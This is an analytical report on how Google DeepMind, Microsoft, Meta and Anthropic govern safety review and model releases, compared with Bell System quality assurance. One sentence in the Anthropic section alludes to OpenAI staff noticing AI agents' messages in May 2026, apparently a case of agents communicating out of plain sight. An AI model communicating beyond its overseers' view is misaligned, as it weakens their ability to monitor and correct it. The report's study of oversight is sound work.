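Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind on August 5, 2026. He and Pichai announced in a joint memo, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the models, frontier research and the Gemini app, and report to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

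The change followed model delays and a string of senior departures, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged DeepMind to move faster at a meeting of hundreds of employees in April. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals. If Google can delay a model for two months to make it more competitive, it can presumably also delay one for a safety test, although the pressure to release is likely to be greater once the model is already late.

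Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026) that the rest of Google was absorbing the lab and that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The change made little formal difference to safety review, since one executive had run both the models and the app since 2024, but DeepMind no longer had its own chief executive. If the engineers are right that the lab is losing independence, its managers may find it harder to resist a launch date that headquarters wants.

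### The move to Global Affairs

Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the responsibility team's transfer, based on an internal email. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarizes the story. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganization in early September. Google effectively confirmed the plan by explaining and defending it. The late-August reports came before the move, so they are better evidence of what Google promised than of how the new arrangement works.

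The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people use chatbots and how the chatbots affect them psychologically. The weapons testing requires early versions of a model and help from people who know how to get the most out of it. The psychological research requires knowing what users do after release, and a central office that deals with every product may be a good place to learn that. Moving out of DeepMind is therefore probably a bigger risk for the weapons testing than for the psychological research.

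Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some also feared it would make cybersecurity threats in new models harder to spot. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from a group that supports whistleblowers, lists the same three concerns as the main ones. Some of the 90 asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Shopifreaks does not name those groups, so it is hard to judge how much safety work remains beside the model builders. Google may have refused to keep the team whole, and some applicants may simply have preferred a research career. Still, trying to change jobs to avoid a reorganization is stronger evidence of doubt than only complaining about it.

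Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said its work would not change, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report based on Quartz's coverage. She said the team would keep its headcount, its computing resources and its access to DeepMind, and that Google would still support publishing its research outside the company.

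These promises are useful, since a team without computing power could do very little testing, but they cover the kinds of access that are easiest to specify. Like von Hippel's machine designers, testers may not know in advance which facts they will need. A tester in another division can request and receive a model without hearing that a researcher noticed something odd about it last week. King's promise of access also depends on cooperation from Kavukcuoglu's organization, which builds the models and has deadlines to meet.

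The complaint about independence is more surprising, because critics of AI labs usually want reviewers outside the builders' reporting line, and this team was leaving it. The concern is that it was moving to Global Affairs, which has to persuade governments to trust Google, and a finding that Gemini could help with a biological weapon makes that harder. Global Affairs managers might want to soften such a result or delay its publication. But they probably care less than Kavukcuoglu does about whether a model ships this month, and they know how much trouble a concealed danger could cause with regulators. The team has exchanged one conflict of interest for another, and which is worse depends largely on whether Global Affairs interferes with the test results. King's assurance about publication is therefore as important as the one about access.

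Google's reasons in 2024 and 2026 are compatible, since Pichai was talking about closeness to the builders and the company later emphasized closeness among the reviewers. In practice, Google had to choose between the two. Trust and Safety handles abuse across all of Google's services and would have fitted awkwardly into an AI lab, so if Google wanted the reviewers in one division, moving the DeepMind team was easier. But the company has not explained why being near the builders mattered less in 2026 than in 2024. The models had become more capable by then, which ought to make early access more valuable.

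Public reporting, at least, continued after the transfer was due. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of short documents describing how the company built and tested each model, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 13, 2026.

### How Google decides on a release

Google's safety framework is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for misalignment and models that speed up AI research. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm.

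Reviewers first work out how a model could cause harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* says staff used published research, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgment to identify ways the model could help an attacker. They acknowledged that their estimates of the harm were highly uncertain. Testers then run "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each critical level. They set an alert slightly below each level in case a model crosses that level before the next full assessment.

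If the model is below every threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If the model reaches one, staff add protections and assess the remaining risk, and for a critical level they must also write a safety case. Google can then release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" decides the remaining risk is acceptable. If the safety case changes materially after release, staff send the changes to the same function.

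Google may consider what other companies have released when it judges misuse risk. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weak safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every lab reasons this way, the least careful lab will set the standard for all of them.

The rules for internal deployment are looser. For the misuse thresholds, Google requires a finding that its deployment protections are adequate before external release but not before internal use, where it relies on existing controls such as background checks and access restrictions to stop employees from misusing a model. For the misalignment and AI research thresholds, the review also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*,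 published in September 2025, had applied the equivalent review to "large scale" internal uses. The new wording should cover a small but dangerous project, though it could leave out a very large one that managers consider routine.

The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and names no committee or officer. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new thresholds and tighter security but calls this section "thin". It also objects that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

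Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) gives more detail. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it is probably the unnamed "function", or part of it. Applications built on the models go through separate expert reviews and forums. The AGI Futures Council sits above these. It is made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, and it advises the board and management on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. Google does not say that the council can block a release, whereas OpenAI's board committee can.

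On this account, a forum inside the division that builds a model has the authority to stop it. If Google kept the forum there in September, the people who test for weapons risks now report to Global Affairs, while the forum that uses their findings is part of DeepMind. That could work well if the forum has to hear from the testers directly and they can take a disagreement to Pichai, but it would work badly if they submit a report and someone in DeepMind presents it for them. Google has not said who sits on the forum or how often it has refused a model.

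A Google red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from Apollo Research and other outside evaluators. However, the number of exercises doesn't show how many changed a launch, and outside testers can only advise Google.

### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

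Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, without a model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations", and that a card was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card a week later.

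Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, twenty-two days after releasing the model. In it, Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, one of them "coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed on June 17, twelve weeks after the public could first use the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter.

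If the spokesperson was right, the safety review was finished by the time of release and only the model card was late. Cards are published largely so that outsiders can check such claims, and nobody outside Google could do so in those first three weeks. The delay also suggests that Google did not make publication a condition of release. If the reviewers had already written up their findings for the people approving the launch, a short public summary should not have taken three more weeks.

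Part of the dispute is about what counts as a release. Google renamed the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" in a later version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. The safety framework then in force had a similar gap. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in February that a governance body had to approve the safety case for a model at a critical level before "general availability", so the public could try an experimental version before that approval. Version 3.0 closed this gap in September 2025 by requiring approval before any external deployment. Version 3.1 exempts low-risk releases, but defines these as small, private ones, such as access for a few trusted testers. Google has not said whether the dispute prompted the change.

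Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, publishing a report on its risks at launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also contains more information than the earlier cards. But the framework's section on disclosure sets no deadline for publishing a card, and the public index gives only one date for each model, usually the date of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is June 27, 2025, so the index does not show that the first card was late.

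## Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic: a joint board, product reviewers and a named officer

OpenAI and Google both sell products built on models they train themselves. For several years, Microsoft's best-known AI products ran on models that OpenAI had trained, and the two companies set up a joint board to review models before release. Meta planned to hand most of its product risk reviews to software and the product teams. Anthropic makes one named officer responsible for carrying out its safety framework.

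### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

According to a 2023 account by Microsoft, the company and OpenAI established the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law or public commitment required such a review. They agreed that a model reaching certain capability thresholds had to be reviewed before it was released for the first time or used in a product. The review included finding out what the model could do. The companies used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

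A joint board made sense because each company knew things the other didn't. Only a few teams at Microsoft could see the inner workings of OpenAI's models, such as the code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times. OpenAI had never run a search engine and knew less about the people who used Bing. But the board's members had no common boss, so if OpenAI objected to Microsoft's plans for Bing, it had to negotiate with Microsoft, its largest investor.

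In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The users did not know they were using it. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, but later confirmed that it had tried an early version there and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

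The confirmation settles the main fact, though the claim that OpenAI advised against the test still rests on the New Yorker's reporting. Microsoft's staff may have thought of a small trial as an experiment and not a release, much as Google later called a public model "experimental", but it made no difference to the people using Bing. The denial is also worrying because, if Microsoft's spokesperson made it in good faith, the people answering for the company did not know which model Bing had used on the public. A reviewer who relied on them would not have known either.

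The test did produce useful safety knowledge. Users of a Bing chatbot in India, apparently in the same trial, were complaining about its behavior in November 2022, though Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported this only after the wider launch. Microsoft launched the new Bing, with GPT-4 among its underlying models, in February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). OpenAI had reportedly warned that the service was not ready (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*). Within a week, users found that the chatbot went wrong in long conversations, and Microsoft limited them to five messages per chat and 50 a day. Microsoft could have set that limit before the launch if the complaints from India had reached someone who understood them and could delay the product.

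It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models. Even if it does, a board shared with one supplier can cover only part of what Microsoft sells, because Microsoft has begun training its own general-purpose models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, and its applications can combine models from several companies. Most of the safety review therefore has to happen inside Microsoft.

### What the Office of Responsible AI does now

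Much of that work goes through Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central corporate office. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, it sets company-wide policies, defines how the company governs AI, provides resources to the teams that must follow the policies, reviews sensitive uses and helps shape public policy. Its public policy role creates a milder form of the conflict at Google, where the weapons testers now belong to the division that lobbies governments.

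A use is sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing explains that product teams have to notify the office of any such use and take extra steps. The office also decides which uses to restrict across the company. This makes it the closest thing to a technical authority at any of the five AI companies.

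The office reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. That is nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 cases since 2019. More than 30 percent of them involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent were systems that Microsoft had built for particular customers. Over the same period, the company reviewed almost 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day.

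Microsoft doesn't study every product in depth, because no central team could do that for ten products a day. Instead, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated system sends them the requirements that fit the product's level of risk. Microsoft has added quality checks on this sorting. Its AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, so most products were released without one. That is reasonable if the sorting is accurate. The counts measure the reviewers' workload, but not how many products they delayed or stopped.

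The office's Emerging Technologies program, which began in 2025, advises teams working on new capabilities, such as models that remember earlier conversations or operate a computer, before Microsoft has written formal rules for them. A questionnaire can't deal with capabilities this new. The program resembles the early involvement that Mark Chen wanted at OpenAI, but its advisers remain outside the research organization.

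The Responsible AI Council oversees the office. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council. It brings together corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, and senior leaders hold oversight meetings with it every quarter. The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board oversees the whole program. A dispute between a reviewer and a product team can therefore reach people senior enough to settle it, but some of them also have products to sell. Quarterly meetings are too slow for a launch next week, so the outcome of an urgent case probably depends on how much the office's staff can insist on by themselves.

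The India test would still be hard for this system to catch, because the office can review only what somebody reports to it, and a team that thinks a trial is too small to mention will not fill in the form.

### Meta's safety staff between research and product

Meta had run a research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), for almost ten years before it created a separate product group for generative AI in February 2023. It also had a Responsible AI team, which worked across the company on problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. In November 2023, Meta split up this team, moving most of its members to the generative AI product group and others to the teams that build AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

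This was nearly the opposite of OpenAI's later decision to put its safety teams under a research executive, although the generative AI group that Meta's former Responsible AI staff joined trained the Llama models as well as shipping products. The staff could presumably see test results earlier and suggest changes while there was still time to make them. But they now worked for managers with launch dates to meet, and Meta no longer had one team whose main job was to compare risks across its products.

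Review before release was especially important for Llama because Meta let outsiders download the models' weights and couldn't take them back afterward. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can still restrict a feature when complaints arrive, as Microsoft did with Bing.

In June 2025, Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and brought FAIR, the model builders and the AI product teams into it. Putting research and product under one person should make handoffs easier, since he can tell both sides to cooperate. He can also be the one who settles a safety disagreement between a researcher and a product manager, and he was under heavy pressure to catch up with rival labs.

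### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has a separate system for reviewing changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It covers everyday product risks, such as harm to privacy or to children, more than the catastrophic risks in frontier labs' safety frameworks. For years, human reviewers had to approve an update before it could go to billions of users, so they had the authority to block it.

In May 2025, Meta was planning to automate up to 90 percent of these risk assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including ones that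 involved new risks or whose teams wanted more advice. But human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to have it.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not judged mainly on privacy. Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outsiders regularly find problems in new Meta products that the company should have taken more seriously.

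Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it audits those decisions, and that human experts would still handle new and complex ones. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the change would simplify decisions and empower product teams. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, Meta said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which led to compulsory privacy reviews of Meta's products, gave the company strong reasons to spend.

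There is a good case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that people can only do so much and that automated systems could cut duplicated work if humans check them. Reviewers who don't have to approve a new button color have more time to examine a feature that shows strangers a teenager's location. The 90 percent figure isn't alarming in itself, because most updates to a large app are probably minor and the remaining tenth could contain nearly all the serious risks.

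Picking out that tenth is difficult because a questionnaire can cover only dangers its writers have already thought of, and under Meta's plan the people who wanted to launch a project decided whether it was new or complex. Even if they were honest, they might not recognize an unfamiliar risk, as one would expect from Szulanski's work on absorptive capacity. Microsoft also begins with a questionnaire, but it requires teams to send sensitive uses to a central office. The documents also undercut Meta's assurance about low-risk decisions, because they show the company considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Audits can correct the system over time, but if they happen after launch, they find mistakes only after users have encountered them.

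The plan treated users in the European Union differently. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data there. Meta could therefore keep a more demanding process in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has had a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and requires the company to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, receives reports of breaches,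 and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

A named officer makes it clear who has to approve a decision, whereas members of a committee can each assume that someone else has looked into a problem. But the officer doesn't have to be independent of the people building the models. Anthropic sets no rule about the officer's reporting line, and in October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models and is senior enough to be hard to ignore, but he also has an obvious interest in seeing the research succeed.

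Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal ones that pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated AI research than earlier models did. Anthropic's specialists write the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

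In an ordinary case, two executives decide whether to deploy and the overseers learn of the decision afterward. The officer's duty to approve deployments implies a right to refuse, but Anthropic does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

The rule is stricter when Anthropic relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, the claim that its own models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI and Google make similar allowances for rivals' behavior, but neither names an outside body that has to agree. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research group that studies AI policy, points out that Anthropic can also use these reports to state that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even while it carries on. The weakness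 of the approval rule is that somebody has to judge whether the marginal risk argument played a "major role" in the decision, and that will presumably be the same two executives.

Outside reviewers have a limited role at Anthropic. The company must obtain an external review of a report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism of it. But they receive the report within a week of the board and the trust and have 30 days to comment, so the executives have ordinarily already decided by the time the reviewers comment.

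### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and hears promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic (2026) publishes a separate policy on reporting and retaliation.

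Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, so many people could object if the public version were misleading. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. That is a fair reason, but other staff, who might notice mistakes outside their own specialty, now see a version with some details removed.

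These protections are more detailed than those at most workplaces, but they work best when someone has seen a clear violation. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' messages in May 2026 had not seen one. Employees also have fewer breaches to report when a policy has fewer firm requirements, and Anthropic removed some important ones earlier in 2026.

### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of stock that pays no money but lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its members in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the members are independent of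 management and investors and advise the company on major decisions about AI's risks.

The trust gained more direct influence over safety review in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers. It also gets regular briefings. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions but opaque. The agreement that governs the trust is not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026), so outsiders can't check how the trust could be changed or dissolved.

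The trust's independence is also less clear in practice. In August 2026, one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had been lenient toward the company, but a trustee who might later want a job there has a reason to avoid conflict with it. In October, the trust temporarily lacked a board majority because one of its four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the rules then in force the chief executive broke ties.

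Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven founders kept special stock with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them elect the other three directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, if the trust wants to appoint one "designated" director, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

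The staff vote is unusual. Employees know far more about the company than ordinary shareholders do, and might defend a director who asked awkward questions. They might equally side with managers they like, or worry about the value of their shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned as chief executive four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees have less direct control, because they choose directors and do not run the company. A trustee who wanted to stop a release outside the special approval process would first have to persuade the board.

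### Changes to Anthropic's commitments

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's policy is that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said that if it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

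This kind of promise is most valuable when competitors are being careless, which is when Anthropic no longer wants to be bound by it. A reviewer who wants to delay a model can no longer cite it, and may have to argue about what rivals are doing and whether a delay would help the world.

Anthropic answers that one cautious company can't make the world safe. If Anthropic paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may well be right, but any lab could use it, and it is hardest to test from inside a company that profits from continuing.

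Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good safety measures and its own are worse. Both promises depend on knowing a lot about other companies' secret work, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information. An April 2026 revision made explicit that the company may consider a pause in other circumstances too.

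Anthropic also replaced some of the old requirements with a public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress on them. The goals are not "hard commitments". One was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A goal like this can push a company to do useful work, but it doesn't give anyone the right to hold back a model if the work is late.

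At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that the company will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to, especially as it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. However, a pause on general release need not stop training or use by Anthropic's own staff. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's present policy relies mainly on its executives' willingness to do so.

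## Bell System and DuPont: two central laboratories in the mid-twentieth century

Until 1984, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, dominated the US telephone industry. One subsidiary, Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a quality assurance department, and the system's manufacturer could not ship equipment that had failed inspection unless that department agreed. The chemical company DuPont also had a central laboratory, the Haskell Laboratory, where toxicologists studied whether the company's chemicals could harm people. They learned a good deal about PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon, but managers elsewhere in the company decided whether to keep using it.

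### From the laboratory to the telephone network

Bell Labs designed telephone equipment, Western Electric manufactured it, and the Bell operating companies used it to provide local service. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026), as excerpted on Slashdot, suggests that the Labs' real secret may have been this connection to a huge factory business and a working network.

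The arrangement also allowed one part of the system to save money at another's expense. Murphy (1956), in *The Role of Quality Assurance in the Bell System*, gave the example of a manufacturer that cuts its costs and accidentally shortens a product's life. A designer might also write a specification that costs more than its purpose justifies. In both cases the operating companies, and eventually their customers, would pay. Inspectors sent to the factories by each company would have duplicated each other's work, so AT&T had one central department act for all the companies. Murphy, who worked there, called quality assurance "a judicial function" and distinguished it from the quality control that Western Electric carried out on its own production.

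### Why inspection engineering moved to Bell Labs

According to Miranti's *From Product Inspection to Statistical Quality Control*, the Bell System at first divided quality work among AT&T, Western Electric and the operating companies. From about 1913, regulation and technical limits made it much harder for the company to keep expanding its network outward. Its managers turned to automation, lower costs and more reliable equipment, which gave them a reason to take inspection more seriously.

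Western Electric formed an inspection engineering department, whose staff included the physicist Walter Shewhart. NIST, the US standards institute, dates his sketch of a modern control chart to May 16, 1924. A control chart plots the results of successive samples between two limits. Results inside the limits probably differ only by chance. If one falls outside, this suggests that something in the factory has changed and that an engineer should look for the cause.

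During the First World War, the future Bell Labs was still Western Electric's Engineering Department (*Bell Laboratories and the War*, Bell Laboratories Record, 1942). In January 1925 it became a separate company, half owned by AT&T and half by Western Electric. The inspection engineers changed employers mainly because the whole engineering organization did.

The move still helped, because the people who wrote the inspection rules no longer worked for the manufacturer and had the designers as colleagues. However, Western Electric's employees continued to do much of the routine inspecting, so the Labs' quality center relied on them for much of its evidence. *The Quality Measurement Plan (QMP)* (1981) describes Western Electric's inspection groups as the center's "agents". The center was also less independent of the designers than of the factory, because it belonged to the company that had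 designed the equipment.

### One sampling plan in numbers

A factory that made parts by the thousand couldn't economically test every one. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to decide how many parts to test and when to reject a batch. Harold Dodge worked on quality for the Bell System from 1917 to 1958, according to ASQ, a professional society for quality specialists.

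A later paper, *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), contains a worked example. A factory submits a lot of 1,000 parts. The buyer wants a lot with 3 percent defective parts to have no more than a 10 percent chance of passing on the sample. Normally, only 0.45 percent of the factory's parts are defective. Under the plan, an inspector picks 170 parts at random and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective. If three or more are defective, someone must inspect the other 830 parts too, and correct or replace every defective one.

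A lot with 3 percent defective contains 30 bad parts, and a sample of 170 would include about five of them on average. Finding two or fewer would be fairly unlikely, and the plan sets that chance at about 10 percent. At the factory's normal quality, the sample would include fewer than one bad part on average, and the lot would pass 95.8 percent of the time. The remaining 4.2 percent is the chance that an ordinary lot will need full inspection. The average number of parts to inspect is therefore:

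170 + 0.042 × (1,000 − 170) ≈ 205

Other combinations would protect the buyer equally well but involve more work. This table gives some of the alternatives that Dodge and Romig calculated.

| Parts in sample | Defective parts allowed | Chance of full inspection at normal quality | Average parts inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
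| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

A plan like this sets in advance what happens when the inspector finds the third defective part, so the inspector and the factory manager have little to argue about. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to improve its process, since inspecting bad lots in full is expensive.

But the mathematics assumes that inspectors never overlook a defect, and the method only checks parts against a specification, so it will miss any danger the specification leaves out. Dodge and Romig also warned that sampling might be unsuitable for characteristics so vital that inspectors should check every part. The method is harder still to apply at a frontier lab, which releases a few very different models rather than thousands of nearly identical parts.

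### What the quality staff could stop

If a lot failed inspection, Western Electric could ship it only with the quality assurance department's agreement. When appropriate, the department discussed the lot with the operating company buying it. The department therefore had a form of stop authority, and it also resembled a technical authority because it controlled exceptions to the requirements.

In 1954, about 98 percent by value of the failed lots submitted for approval eventually went to the operating companies. Murphy reported that these lots made up only about 1 percent of everything the companies bought. The high approval rate doesn't prove the department was lenient, because lots with serious defects rarely got as far as being considered, and accepting a useful part with a slightly wrong finish may be reasonable. The figures also don't show how often the department refused a lot that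 Western Electric badly wanted to ship.

The department also received reports on equipment already in use. The operating companies sent in around 5,000 engineering complaints a year. About half came from the ordinary level of defects that the system considered economically tolerable, and another tenth needed only a quick check. The remaining 40 percent, or about 2,000 a year, needed a proper investigation, in which an engineer often examined the faulty part. About fifteen field engineers around the country handled roughly 60 percent of all complaints and passed the rest to the Labs. The complaints also helped the department check whether its standards were right.

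Every year the department chose 40 or 50 products for a closer study called a quality survey. A quality specialist from the Labs, a representative of the regular inspectors and a representative of the manufacturer each wrote a report on the product. They then met at the factory, watched people make the product, and agreed on what to change and who should do it. Their recommendations could go to the designer, the factory, the inspectors or the quality department itself, and the specialist followed up on them. This is a good way to deal with the sticky information that von Hippel described, because the specialist goes to the factory before deciding which facts matter.

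Murphy described a group of about 80 specialists, field engineers and statisticians who could see designs, production and complaints, and had a recognized say in what the factory shipped. He was writing about his own department in the company magazine, so he probably presented it at its best.

### Morton's barriers and bonds

Jack Morton, a Bell Labs engineer who worked on vacuum tubes and the transistor, had a rule for connecting separate groups. He spent 35 years at the Labs and was vice president of electronic technology when he died in 1971 (Sparks, *Jack Andrew Morton*). He was interested in turning research into products, but his rule is also useful for thinking about safety review.

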